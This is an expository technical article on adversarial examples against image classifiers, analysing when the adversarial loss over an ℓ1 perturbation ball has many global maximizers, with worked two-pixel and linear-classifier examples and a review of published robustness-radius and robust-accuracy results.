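# Multiple Global Maximizers of the Adversarial Loss over an ℓ1 Ball

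## The adversarial loss and the ℓ1 ball

An adversarial example is an input, in most research an image, that someone has altered slightly so that a trained classifier mislabels it. The attacker adds a vector δ, called the perturbation, to the original input x, and a budget ε limits the size of δ. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) lists vision for autonomous cars, face recognition and malware detection among the machine learning applications where such inputs are a security concern.

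To find a harmful perturbation, the attacker picks a loss, which measures the classifier's error, and searches within the budget for a perturbation δ that maximizes it. There may be more than one. Under the ℓ1 norm, which sums the absolute changes to all the pixels, a perturbation that changes a few dozen pixels strongly may have the same size as one that changes thousands faintly, and both may reach the maximum loss. Which perturbations tie depends on the loss and on the shapes of the classifier's decision boundary and the set of permitted perturbations.

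### Logits, margins and losses

A classifier with K classes turns an input into K numbers, the logits f₁, …, f_K, and outputs the class with the largest one. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs where two classes share first place. Write y for the true class of x. The margin

$$m(\delta)=\max_{i\neq y} f_i(x+\delta)-f_y(x+\delta)$$

compares the strongest wrong class with the true one. It is negative while the classifier is right, zero where the true class ties with a rival for the lead, and positive once the classifier is wrong.

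Several losses recur in work on attacks. The misclassification loss, or 0/1 loss, is 1 if m(δ) > 0 and 0 otherwise. The margin loss is m(δ) itself. The clipped margin loss is the smaller of m(δ) and a small positive cap, so all clear misclassifications score the same. Liang, Liang and colleagues set the cap at 0.01 in both *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond $\ell_p$ Metrics* (2022) and *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023). Their solver has to balance the loss against violations of the size limit, and an unbounded loss can outweigh those violations. Clipping does little harm, since any positive margin is already a successful attack.

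Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, converts the logits into probabilities $p_i=e^{f_i}/\sum_j e^{f_j}$ and takes minus the logarithm of the true class's probability:

$$\mathrm{CE}(\delta)=-\log p_y=\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{i\neq y}e^{f_i(x+\delta)-f_y(x+\delta)}\Bigr).$$

The sum has K − 1 terms, the largest of which is $e^{m(\delta)}$, so cross-entropy lies between $\log(1+e^{m})$ and $\log(1+(K-1)e^{m})$. With two classes these bounds are equal, and cross-entropy and the margin rank perturbations the same way. With more classes the rankings can differ, because cross-entropy also depends on the lower-scoring wrong classes. The classifier is wrong if cross-entropy is above ln K (about 2.3 for ten classes) and right if it is below ln 2. Between these values, it may be either.

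A small example shows how much the choice of loss matters. Suppose a classifier has three classes, class 1 is the true class, and the attacker can choose from only four perturbations.

| Perturbation | Logits | Misclassification loss | Margin loss | Clipped margin loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 1.5, −3.0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| B | 1.0, 1.4, 1.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 1.38 |
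| C | 1.0, 1.005, −3.0 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.70 |
| D | 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 1.03 |

Under the misclassification loss, A, B and C tie for the maximum. Under the clipped margin loss, only A and B tie. A alone has the highest margin loss, and B alone has the highest cross-entropy. Cross-entropy also ranks D above A, although A fools the classifier and D does not.

The cross-entropy ranking also depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all logits by ten changes neither the classifier's decisions nor the order of the margins, but it raises the cross-entropy to 5.01 for A and 4.70 for B, so A becomes the best perturbation. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out that when a classifier gives the true class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of cross-entropy is so small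 that computer arithmetic rounds it to zero, and an attack that follows gradients cannot move. The margin is easier to interpret than cross-entropy, because the largest margin is positive if a permitted perturbation fools the classifier.

### Two optimization problems

In image classification a valid input has every pixel between 0 and 1. This requirement on x + δ is the box constraint. (A colour image has three numbers per point, one for each colour channel, and the literature often calls each of these numbers a pixel. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 photographs in ten classes, thus has n = 3 × 32 × 32 = 3072 pixels.) The first problem is to maximize a chosen loss L within the budget:

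$$\max_{\delta}\; L(\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_1\le\varepsilon,\;\; x+\delta\in[0,1]^n.$$

The second drops the budget and looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision:

$$r=\min_{\delta}\;\|\delta\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad m(\delta)\ge 0,\;\; x+\delta\in[0,1]^n.$$

The number r is the robustness radius of the input. It does not depend on any loss, only on where the decision boundary runs.

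The two problems are connected because a permitted perturbation with a margin of at least zero exists exactly when r ≤ ε. If ε equals r, the largest margin is zero. The second problem counts this tie as a changed decision, while the misclassification loss is still 0 everywhere because it needs a strictly positive margin. For a single input, how to treat the tie is a matter of convention. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly after an attack at a fixed budget. Someone who knew every input's radius could read off robust accuracy at every budget. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) claims this advantage for attacks on the second problem. Exact radii are rarely available, however, because finding them is NP-hard for non-trivial classifiers and exact methods take too much computation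 for large networks.

The first problem has a maximum by the extreme value theorem, which states that a continuous function on a nonempty, closed and bounded set attains its largest value. The permitted perturbations form such a set, which contains at least δ = 0. The logits of the usual neural networks vary continuously with the input, so the margin, clipped margin and cross-entropy losses are continuous too. The misclassification loss is discontinuous, but it also attains a maximum because it takes only two values. In the second problem, the perturbations with m(δ) ≥ 0 form a closed set, which has a point nearest the origin if it is nonempty. Under the strict condition m(δ) > 0, an attacker could keep finding smaller perturbations closer to the boundary without reaching a smallest one.

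The optimal value in each problem is unique. If two perturbations both attain the maximum loss, neither loss exceeds the other, so the losses are equal. The perturbations themselves need not be equal. The set of perturbations that attain the maximum, called the maximizer set, may hold one point, several separate points or a continuum. Likewise, many perturbations of size r may touch the decision boundary, but they all give the same radius.

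### The shape of the ℓ1 ball

The ℓ1 ball of radius ε is the set of all δ whose coordinates have absolute values that sum to at most ε. With two pixels it is a square standing on one corner, with vertices at (±ε, 0) and (0, ±ε). With three pixels it is an octahedron, which has 6 vertices, 12 edges and 8 triangular faces. With n pixels it is a polytope, a solid with flat faces, with 2n vertices and 2ⁿ faces of dimension n − 1.

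These flat parts of the surface, from vertices and edges up to the largest sides, are the ball's faces. A vertex uses the whole budget to brighten or darken one pixel by ε. A point on an edge, away from its ends, splits the budget between two pixels. In general, a point in the interior of a k-dimensional face changes exactly k + 1 pixels, each in a fixed direction, by amounts that add up to ε. Each choice of k + 1 pixels and their directions gives one face, so there are $2^{k+1}\binom{n}{k+1}$ faces of dimension k. For a CIFAR-10 image, the ball has 6,144 vertices and 18,868,224 edges, and the number of highest-dimensional faces has 925 digits. Points inside the ball leave some of the budget unused.

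Of the other two common balls, the ℓ2 ball limits Euclidean length and is round, with no flat parts. The ℓ∞ ball limits the largest change to any single pixel, so it is a cube, and each pixel can change by the full ε regardless of the others. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, work out the best perturbation in each ball for a linear loss with slope wᵢ in pixel i, without the box constraint. In the ℓ∞ ball it moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its slope, in the ℓ2 ball it moves each pixel in proportion to its slope, and in the ℓ1 ball it puts the whole budget on the pixel with the steepest slope. Their usual budgets are 12 for ℓ1, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞. An ℓ1 budget of 12 is enough to turn twelve pixels from 0 to 1, or to shift all 3,072 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image by 1/256, about one brightness level in an ordinary image file.

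At that budget, a vertex of the ball would move one pixel by 12, but the box constraint prevents any pixel from moving by more than 1. The box therefore excludes every vertex and every face on which fewer than twelve pixels change. In a uniformly grey image at 0.5, each pixel can move by at most 0.5, so an attacker must change at least 24 pixels to use the whole budget. The corners of the permitted set that lie on the surface of the ball are points where every changed pixel, except at most one, has reached 0 or 1.

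Croce and Hein show in the 2021 paper that the best linear step has this form. It ranks the pixels by steepness, pushes each in turn as far as the box allows, and gives the last one whatever remains of the budget. For an image with uniformly random pixels, the expected number of changed pixels exceeds 2ε over a reasonable range of budgets, which is consistent with a random pixel having on average half a unit of room in any given direction. They also found a flaw in earlier ℓ1 attacks, which projected a point onto the ball and then clipped it to the box. The result is never farther from x than the exact projection onto the permitted set, and under fairly weak conditions it is strictly closer, so these attacks cannot reach part of that set.

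### Global, near-global and local maximizers

A global maximizer is a permitted perturbation whose loss is at least as high as that of every other permitted perturbation. A near-maximizer has a loss within a stated tolerance of the maximum, and the term has no definite meaning without that tolerance. (Liang and colleagues, who drew whole regions of optimal perturbations in an ℓ1 ball in 2023, refer to "global or near-global maximizers" without stating a tolerance.) A local maximizer has a loss at least as high as that of every permitted perturbation in some neighbourhood of it, but its loss may be far below the global maximum.

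A successful attack is any permitted perturbation with a positive margin. If at least one exists, the successful attacks are exactly the global maximizers of the misclassification loss. If none exists, the misclassification loss is 0 for every permitted perturbation, so all of them are global maximizers, including δ = 0. Under the margin loss, a successful attack can have a loss far below the maximum, as C does in the table, where its loss is 0.005 and the maximum is 0.5.

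Mądry and colleagues studied local maxima in ℓ∞ balls around images of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. For each of several images, they started a gradient-based search from 100,000 random points and recorded the cross-entropy at which it levelled off. The final values were close together, without outliers. Pairs of the resulting perturbations were about as far apart as random points in the ball and were nearly perpendicular, and the loss dipped along the straight line between them. This is good evidence for many separate peaks of similar height, but not for exact ties, and it comes from ℓ∞ balls rather than ℓ1 balls. It also doesn't rule out an isolated higher peak, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge.

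Four search methods appear often in this literature. Projected gradient ascent, which most papers call PGD (for "descent"), repeatedly takes a step that should raise the loss, then moves the result to the nearest permitted point. APGD, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, adds momentum and, when progress stalls, halves the step and restarts from the best point so far. FAB, which they introduced in 2019 for the second problem, treats the decision boundary near the current point as flat, projects onto it within the box and moves the result back towards x. PWCF, by Liang and colleagues, combines the many pixel constraints into a few and passes either problem to a general-purpose solver, PyGRANSO, which can check how nearly a solution satisfies the conditions for an optimum.

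None of these methods certifies a global maximum for a large network, so a failed search does not prove that an input is safe. Any error in measured robust accuracy is therefore an overestimate, sometimes a large one. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, an ensemble that includes APGD and FAB, on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It found attacks within the budget that the original evaluations had missed, lowering the measured robust accuracy of 13 models by more than 10%.

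## Why a whole region of perturbations can be optimal

Different attacks on the same image can return very different perturbations. In 2023, Liang and colleagues offered a brief geometric explanation. They drew a two-dimensional ℓ1 ball and shaded the two regions beyond the decision boundary, one on the left and one at the top. Every shaded point is a global maximizer of the misclassification loss, so there can be infinitely many if the budget is larger than the robustness radius. Perturbations in the left region are denser than those at the top, meaning they spread the change more evenly across the coordinates. Two solvers that both solve the problem therefore return different patterns if they stop in different regions.

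The drawing has no numbers and leaves out the box constraint. A small numerical example makes it easier to check which steps of the argument hold in general and what happens to the shaded regions under a different loss.

### Two pixels and two boundaries

Take an image with two pixels, a perturbation δ = (u, v) and a budget ε = 1, and ignore the box constraint for now. The classifier has three classes. The true class has logit 0 everywhere, and the two wrong classes have the logits

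$$A=-u-v-0.8,\qquad B=v-0.7.$$

At δ = 0 both are negative, so the classifier is correct. Class A overtakes the true class when u + v falls below −0.8, for instance when the attacker darkens each pixel by slightly more than 0.4. Class B overtakes it when the attacker brightens the second pixel by more than 0.7.

The ball has area 2. Class A occupies a strip of area 0.20 along the lower left edge, between the vertices (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Class B occupies a triangle at the top with base 0.6, height 0.3 and area 0.09. Together they cover 0.29, or 14.5% of the ball, and every point in them has misclassification loss 1. The smallest perturbation that reaches class B's boundary is (0, 0.7), which has ℓ1 norm 0.7. Reaching class A's boundary requires a norm of at least 0.8, so the robustness radius is r = 0.7.

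To compare the patterns, Liang and colleagues divide a perturbation's ℓ1 norm by its ℓ2 norm. With two pixels, this sparsity measure runs from 1, when only one pixel changes, to √2 ≈ 1.41, when both change equally. It is 1.41 at (−0.5, −0.5), in the middle of the strip's outer edge, and 1 at (0, 1), the tip of the triangle. But it is also 1 at (−1, 0) and (0, −1), which are in the strip, and about 1.31 near the triangle's lower corners. Averaged over area, the measure is about 1.23 in the strip and 1.11 in the triangle. Perturbations in the strip are therefore denser on average, but a sparse one could have come from either region.

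### From two loss values to an open region

The misclassification loss has only two values, so all successful attacks have the same loss. The perturbation (0, 0.71), which moves the input barely past the decision boundary, has the same loss as (0, 1), which moves it well past.

The second premise, that the budget ε exceeds the radius r, needs a small correction. It should require a permitted perturbation with a positive margin, because the radius guarantees only a tie between classes and a successful attack needs a strictly positive margin. The margin usually turns positive just beyond the boundary, but not always. Suppose a classifier of a one-pixel image has the margin m(u) = −(u − 0.5)². Its radius is 0.5, but no perturbation fools it, because the margin rises to zero and then falls. The box constraint can have a similar effect if the nearest boundary point lies where a pixel has already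 reached 0 or 1 and the margin would turn positive only further out. For most inputs, the corrected premise is probably equivalent to ε > r.

The third premise is that the logits are continuous, so small enough changes to a successful attack leave its margin positive. At (0, 0.85) the logit of class B is 0.15. This logit changes by at most as much as v does, so every perturbation less than 0.15 away in ℓ1 distance also succeeds. These perturbations form a ball that takes up half of the triangle. More generally, if the margin changes by at most L per unit of ℓ1 distance, the classifier is wrong everywhere in the ℓ1 ball of radius m/L around a successful attack with margin m.

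Part of that small ball may lie outside the permitted set. For example, the attack (0, 1) uses the whole budget and lies on the surface. Shrinking it slightly to (0, 0.99) brings it inside and keeps its margin positive, and a small enough ball around the new point fits within the budget. The same argument works with the box constraint, because the permitted set is convex and has an interior. The attacker can therefore move any successful attack slightly towards an interior point and keep its margin positive. So if one successful attack exists, there is an open region of them, which contains infinitely many, and Liang and colleagues did not need to ignore the box to reach that conclusion.

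The contrast between dense and sparse regions depends on ignoring the limits on pixel values, at least in the example. Suppose both pixels start at mid-grey, 0.5. Each can move by at most 0.5, which leaves a permitted square of area 1. The second pixel cannot rise by 0.7, so the triangle is excluded. Only a corner of the strip remains, next to (−0.5, −0.5), with area 0.02. There are still infinitely many maximizers, but all of them are dense. The effect is probably milder for a real image, where the attacker can divide the budget among thousands of pixels.

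An infinite set can still be a very small part of the ball. The part of an n-dimensional ℓ1 ball where one chosen pixel rises by more than r is half of a smaller ball with radius ε − r, so its share of the volume is

$$\tfrac12\left(1-\frac{r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{n}.$$

The triangle, with n = 2 and r/ε = 0.7, fills 4.5% of the ball. At the same ratio, the corresponding region for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, fills less than one part in 10¹⁶⁰⁶. An attacker sampling the ball at random would almost certainly never hit such a region, although a gradient pointing to the right pixel value would lead there quickly. The figure of 14.5% should not be taken as typical of images.

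### Budgets at or below the radius

At budgets below the radius, such as ε = 0.5 in the example, every permitted perturbation has loss 0, so all of them are maximizers. The misclassification loss therefore has infinitely many maximizers at every positive budget, except possibly at ε = r, where the answer depends on convention. The budget premise still matters because without it the maximizers are not attacks.

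At ε = 0.7 the ball touches class B's boundary at the single point (0, 0.7), where the margin is zero. The set of maximizers then depends on an arbitrary choice about how to score a tie between classes. If a tie counts as correct, the loss is still 0 everywhere in the ball, so every perturbation in it is a maximizer. If a tie counts as an error, (0, 0.7) is the only maximizer.

A slightly larger budget opens up only one of the two regions.

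| Budget ε | Area of strip | Area of triangle | Share of ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 8.0% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 14.5% |
| 2 | 2.40 | 1.69 | 51.1% |

When ε is between 0.7 and 0.8, only the triangle exists. For the strip to appear as well, ε must exceed the distance to the second boundary, not just r. We can't infer that second distance from the image's radius.

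### Does the usual budget exceed the radius?

Whether real images meet the budget premise is an empirical question. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 12. Liang and colleagues took it from a public code repository for Maini, Wong and Kolter's work on robustness to several norms at once, and Croce and Hein followed the same work. *S2O* (2026), a paper on a method for improving adversarial training, still uses 12.

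Liang and colleagues estimated the ℓ1 radius of 88 CIFAR-10 images with two solvers, PWCF and FAB.

| Solver | Mean radius | Median radius | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWCF | 12.02 | 7.29 | 11.46 |
| FAB | 13.92 | 10.50 | 12.63 |

Both means are above 12 and both medians are below it, which can happen when a minority of images have large radii. PWCF's mean and median imply that at least 44 of the 88 estimates are no higher than 7.29 and that the other 44 average at least 16.75.

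These estimates may be too large, because an attack doesn't always find the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the distance that an attack finds as an upper bound on the true radius. PWCF also tolerates small violations of its constraints, but these hardly matter when the median is so far below the budget. So an estimate below 12 is good evidence that the premise holds for that image, but an estimate above 12 is much weaker evidence that it fails, because a better solver might find a smaller perturbation.

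Some of the estimates are probably loose. The difference between the two solvers' radii for the same image has a standard deviation of 5.24, so on some images one solver must have missed the minimum by several units. In a separate test on 18 images, Liang and colleagues rewrote the ℓ1 problem so that PWCF handled the change to each pixel through its own upper bound. The estimated radius fell on 17 of the 18, often by a lot, although the classifier and the images were the same. I think the 88 radii show that the premise holds for at least half of the images and leave the rest undecided.

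The workshop version, *Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness* by Liang, Liang and colleagues, says that people set budgets substantially larger than the robustness radius. The full version limits this to the radius "of many samples", and the numbers support this narrower claim.

The result also depends on the classifier. The 88 radii came from a classifier trained on attacks limited by a perceptual distance, which compares two images through the internal activations of a neural network. A histogram comparing 88 estimated radii with the budget of 12 has the same number of images, but its caption doesn't name the model. For robust accuracy at budget 12, Liang and colleagues used a different CIFAR-10 classifier, trained on ℓ1 attacks. APGD with the margin loss reduced its robust accuracy to 0.00%, so the premise held for every test image on that model. Croce and Hein report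 that Maini and colleagues also got little protection from training on ℓ1 attacks, which produced misleading gradients and a model with less than 8% robust accuracy at this budget.

Robust accuracy can be used to check the premise on more classifiers, because each successful attack within the budget proves that the radius is no larger than the budget. Croce and Hein attacked 12 CIFAR-10 classifiers with an ℓ1 version of AutoAttack, using 1,000 test images. For three of these classifiers, the table below shows the share of correctly classified images on which the attack succeeded, calculated from their results.

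| Attacks used in training | Clean accuracy | Fooled within 8 | Fooled within 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 87.1% | 18.9% | 30.8% |
| ℓ2 | 91.5% | 51.7% | 70.6% |
| ℓ∞ | 88.7% | 82.0% | 94.5% |

The attack established the premise for fewer than a third of these images on the ℓ1-trained model, the most robust of the 12, and for nearly all of them on the ℓ∞-trained model.

On most images, an attack can fool a classifier without adversarial training using much less than the usual $\ell_1$ budget of 12. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, ran three attacks on two such CIFAR-10 models with a budget of 4, a third of the usual amount. The attacks made the models misclassify between 89.3% and 96.9% of the images they had originally classified correctly.

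The same experiments also compared dense and sparse attacks. Shirian and colleagues capped the change to any single pixel value, which forces an attack to spread out, and kept the total budget at 4. On one model, a ResNet-18, APGD succeeded on 96.0% of images without the cap and 92.7% with a cap of 16/255. At least 88.7% of the images were therefore vulnerable to both attacks. The cap lowered the median peak change by about 80% and raised the median effective support, which is the square of the sparsity measure, by 146%. To check that this difference in structure did not arise because the capped attacks were smaller, they reran the uncapped attack on the same images with the total size that each capped attack had used, and the difference remained.

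So concentrated and spread-out attacks coexist within the same budget on most images, at least for undefended models. Results were more varied for adversarially trained models. The experiments do not show whether the two kinds of attack lie in separate regions, as in the 2023 drawing, or in one large region that contains both.

### The same boundary under other losses

So far the loss has had only two values. Now keep the two-pixel classifier and the budget of 1, and change only the loss.

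| Perturbation | Logit A | Logit B | Misclassification loss | Margin loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | −1.8 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.922 |
| (−1, 0) | 0.2 | −0.7 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.000 |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | 0.2 | −1.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.925 |
| (0, −1) | 0.2 | −1.7 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.877 |
| (1, 0) | −1.8 | −0.7 | 0 | −0.7 | 0.508 |

The margin loss has a single maximizer, (0, 1), with value 0.3. Logit A never exceeds 0.2 in the ball, and logit B reaches 0.3 only when the perturbation uses the whole budget to brighten the second pixel. The other points of the strip and the triangle still fool the classifier, but they are no longer global maximizers.

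Cross-entropy also has a single maximizer, at (−1, 0), where the loss is about 1.000. The margin there is smaller than at (0, 1), but the other wrong class is much closer behind: logit B is −0.7 at (−1, 0), whereas logit A is −1.8 at (0, 1). The second wrong class also breaks the tie along the strip's outer edge. Logit A is 0.2 on the whole edge, while logit B falls as v falls, so the loss drops from 1.000 at one end to 0.877 at the other. (Checking the four vertices is enough to find these maxima. With logits of this linear form both losses are convex, and a convex function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a vertex.)

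An attacker who switches from the margin loss to cross-entropy moves from one region to the other, even though the classifier is the same. Both maximizers are sparse, since each alters one pixel, and the dense perturbations in the middle of the strip maximize neither loss.

Clipping the margin at 0.01 replaces the single maximizer in this example with whole regions again, because all perturbations with a margin of at least 0.01 now tie. These regions are a strip of area 0.19 and a triangle of area 0.0841. Their total area of about 0.274 is 94.5% of the area in which the classifier is wrong.

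Liang and colleagues also clip cross-entropy, at the logarithm of the number of classes. This has no effect in the example, because the cap for three classes is ln 3, about 1.099, and the loss never rises above 1.000. The only maximizer is still (−1, 0). Multiplying all logits by ten makes the cap take effect in both regions, and perturbations with a total area of about 0.18 then tie for the maximum.

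The set of near-maximizers depends on the tolerance in much the same way. Under the unclipped margin loss with a tolerance of 0.05, the near-maximizers fill only the tip of the triangle, with area 0.0025. With a tolerance of 0.15, they fill a larger tip, with area 0.0225, and a band of area 0.05 along the edge of the strip. Both regions contain near-maximizers only if the tolerance is at least 0.1, the difference between the highest values of the two logits.

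Liang and colleagues partly allow for this in their caption, where they describe "part or the whole" of the shaded regions as global or near-global maximizers, depending on the loss. In the example, that part ranges from 94.5% of the shaded area down to a single point, so whether there are many maximizers depends on the loss as well as the boundary.

The margin loss can also have several maximizers when the highest values of the logits are equal. Changing 0.7 to 0.8 in logit B gives B = v − 0.8, whose highest value is 0.2, at (0, 1). This equals the highest value of A, so the maximizers are the whole edge from (−1, 0) to (0, −1) and the separate vertex (0, 1). All points on the edge tie because logit A has the same slope in both pixels. The search for the smallest perturbation also has several solutions, which are (0, 0.8) and every way of darkening the two pixels by a total of 0.8.

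This tie includes infinitely many points but has no area, and a small change in B breaks it. If the constant in B is 0.801 instead of 0.8, the vertex is no longer a maximizer, and if it is 0.799, the points on the edge no longer are. The same changes only slightly shrink or enlarge the regions that maximize the misclassification loss. Cross-entropy has a single maximizer, (−1, 0), in all three cases.

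## One flat boundary: which perturbations tie

In the two-pixel example, all points on one edge of the ball tied under the margin loss because one logit had the same slope in both pixels. A single flat boundary produces ties in the same way, and a short calculation gives all of them.

Take a linear classifier with two classes. Each logit is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, so the margin has the form

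$$m(\delta)=w\cdot\delta+b=w_1\delta_1+\dots+w_n\delta_n+b.$$

The constant b is the margin of the original image. The slope wᵢ is how much the margin rises when pixel i brightens by one unit. With two classes, cross-entropy has the same maximizers as the margin.

The same problem arises in attacks on deep networks, with the gradient of the loss in place of w. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, describe the usual attack as a series of steepest steps. At each step, the attack computes the gradient at the current point and looks for the v of limited norm that maximizes the product of v and the gradient.

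### The steepest pixels

Ignore the box constraint for now. Every perturbation in the ℓ1 ball satisfies

$$w\cdot\delta\;\le\;\sum_i|w_i||\delta_i|\;\le\;\max_i|w_i|\,\sum_i|\delta_i|\;\le\;\varepsilon\max_i|w_i|.$$

All three inequalities become equalities when the attacker uses the whole budget on a pixel with the largest |wᵢ|, in the direction that raises the margin. The maximum margin is therefore ε times the largest |wᵢ|, plus b.

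The largest |wᵢ| is the ℓ∞ norm of w, written ‖w‖∞, which appears here because it is the dual of the ℓ1 norm. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines the dual norm of a vector w as the largest value of |w·δ| over all δ with norm at most 1. Setting the maximum margin to zero gives the robustness radius of a correctly classified image, r = −b/‖w‖∞. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) states the general version, a 1997 result by Melachrinoudis, for every ℓp norm with p ≥ 1.

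The inequalities also identify the maximizers. If w is not zero, a perturbation reaches the maximum only if it uses the whole budget, changes only pixels with the largest |wᵢ|, and moves each of them in the direction that raises the margin. Write I for the set of steepest pixels and eᵢ for the perturbation that brightens pixel i by 1. The maximizers are

$$\delta=\varepsilon\sum_{i\in I}\lambda_i\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)\,e_i,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_{i\in I}\lambda_i=1.$$

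The perturbations that tie are all the mixtures of the vertices that belong to the steepest pixels. If k pixels tie for steepest, these mixtures form a face of dimension k − 1. If w is zero, the margin is constant and every perturbation in the ball ties.

For w = (3, 3, −2, 1) and ε = 1, the maximum of w·δ is 3. The maximizers are the points (s, 1 − s, 0, 0) with s between 0 and 1, so the attacker can divide the budget between the first two pixels in any proportion.

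An attack has to return one point of the face. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, note that every mixture is optimal and choose the equal split, which they say the attack library cleverhans also uses. Croce and Hein write the solution as a single vertex. Both are correct, but with 100 tied pixels, the sparsity measure is 10 for the equal split and 1 for the vertex.

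### The same boundary in other balls

Keeping w and ε as they are and changing the ball gives the following results.

| Ball | Maximum of w·δ | Maximizers for w = (3, 3, −2, 1), ε = 1 | Several maximizers if |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | ε max \|wᵢ\| = 3 | (s, 1 − s, 0, 0), 0 ≤ s ≤ 1 | several pixels share the largest \|wᵢ\| |
| ℓ2 | ε‖w‖₂ ≈ 4.80 | (0.63, 0.63, −0.42, 0.21) | w = 0 |
| ℓ∞ | ε Σ\|wᵢ\| = 9 | (1, 1, −1, 1) | some wᵢ = 0 |

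The ℓ2 ball allows only one maximizer because it is round. If two different points on its surface tied, their midpoint would have the same margin and lie strictly inside the ball, so the attacker could raise the margin by moving outwards from there.

In the ℓ∞ ball, every pixel with a nonzero slope moves by the full ε, which lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, the amount that *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) derives from the dual norm. A pixel with zero slope can move by any amount between −ε and ε without affecting the margin, so with z such pixels the maximizers form a z-dimensional face of the cube. These ties are common in linear classifiers trained with an ℓ1 penalty on the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. In the ℓ1 ball, zero slopes create no ties unless all slopes are zero.

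ℓp norms with p slightly above 1 also have no ties. For the same w and p = 1.1, the formula of Roth and colleagues gives the single maximizer (0.530, 0.530, −0.009, 0.00001). As p falls towards 1, this point approaches (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), the midpoint of the edge of tied maximizers in the ℓ1 ball.

### Where exact ties come from

Suppose w has a joint probability density, as it does when the slopes are drawn independently from a normal distribution. Two pixels i and j tie only if wᵢ = wⱼ or wᵢ = −wⱼ. Each equation describes a hyperplane, which has zero volume and hence zero probability. An image with 3,072 pixels has 4,717,056 pairs of pixels, and the union of finitely many events of probability zero also has probability zero, so with probability 1 there is one steepest pixel and one maximizer.

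The density has to be joint. If w₂ always equals w₁, the two pixels tie every time, even if each slope has a continuous distribution by itself. Several ordinary features of data and classifiers cause ties in this way.

Duplicated pixels can produce ties. If two pixels have the same value in every training image and their weights start out equal, gradient descent updates both weights identically and they stay equal. If the weights start at different random values, identical updates preserve the difference. Weight sharing can also produce ties. A classifier that begins by averaging each 2-by-2 block across all three colour channels gives all twelve pixel values in the block the same slope, so the steepest block produces a face of dimension at least 11.

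Rounding can also create ties. If a classifier stores each slope as +1 or −1 times a common constant, all n pixels tie. Finer rounding makes ties for the steepest slope less common. Suppose the 3,072 slopes start as independent normal draws, and an eight-bit scheme scales them so that the steepest becomes 127 or −127, then rounds them all to whole numbers. By a rough calculation, a second slope reaches the same absolute value in about 6% of cases. With four bits, where the steepest becomes 7 or −7, this happens in about two thirds of cases.

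Making a linear classifier as robust as possible can produce ties. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* revisits a result by Ben-Tal and colleagues for linearly separable training data. Among the classifiers that score every training image at least 1 on the correct side, the one with the smallest dual norm withstands the largest perturbations. Against ℓ1 attacks, this means minimizing the largest |wᵢ|, which tends to give many slopes the same maximum magnitude.

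Counting constraints gives a lower bound on the number of tied pixels. With n pixels and N training images, this is a linear program with at least n + 1 unknowns, including the n slopes and their common limit. It has an optimal solution at a corner of its feasible set, where at least n + 1 constraints hold with equality. At most N of those come from the training images, so at least n + 1 − N slopes are at the limit. For 3,072 pixels and 1,000 training images, at least 2,073 pixels tie, and the maximizers form a face of dimension 2,072 or more. The assumption of a joint density fails here because minimizing the training objective tends to make slopes equal.

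Near-ties can occur without any of these features. If the two largest slopes are 3 and 2.99 and ε = 1, moving the whole budget from the steeper pixel to the other one lowers the margin by 0.01. At a tolerance of 0.01, every point on the edge between the two vertices is a near-maximizer.

### Filling pixels inside the box

With the box constraint, pixel i can move in the useful direction by at most 1 − xᵢ if wᵢ is positive and xᵢ if wᵢ is negative. The best perturbation fills this room in decreasing order of steepness |wᵢ|, as Croce and Hein showed. Suppose a perturbation changes a shallow pixel while a steeper one still has room. Shifting a small amount t of that change to the steeper pixel leaves the ℓ1 norm unchanged and raises the margin by t times the difference between their absolute slopes, so the original perturbation was not a maximizer.

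With w = (3, 3, −2, 1) and ε = 1 again, the image x = (0.6, 0.7, 0.5, 0.2) has only one maximizer. The first two pixels can rise by 0.4 and 0.3, which uses 0.7 of the budget, and the remaining 0.3 goes to darkening the third pixel. The maximizer is therefore (0.4, 0.3, −0.3, 0), with w·δ = 1.2 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 2.7. The two largest slopes are still equal, but they no longer produce a tie because the attacker raises both pixels to their maximum and doesn't have to choose between them.

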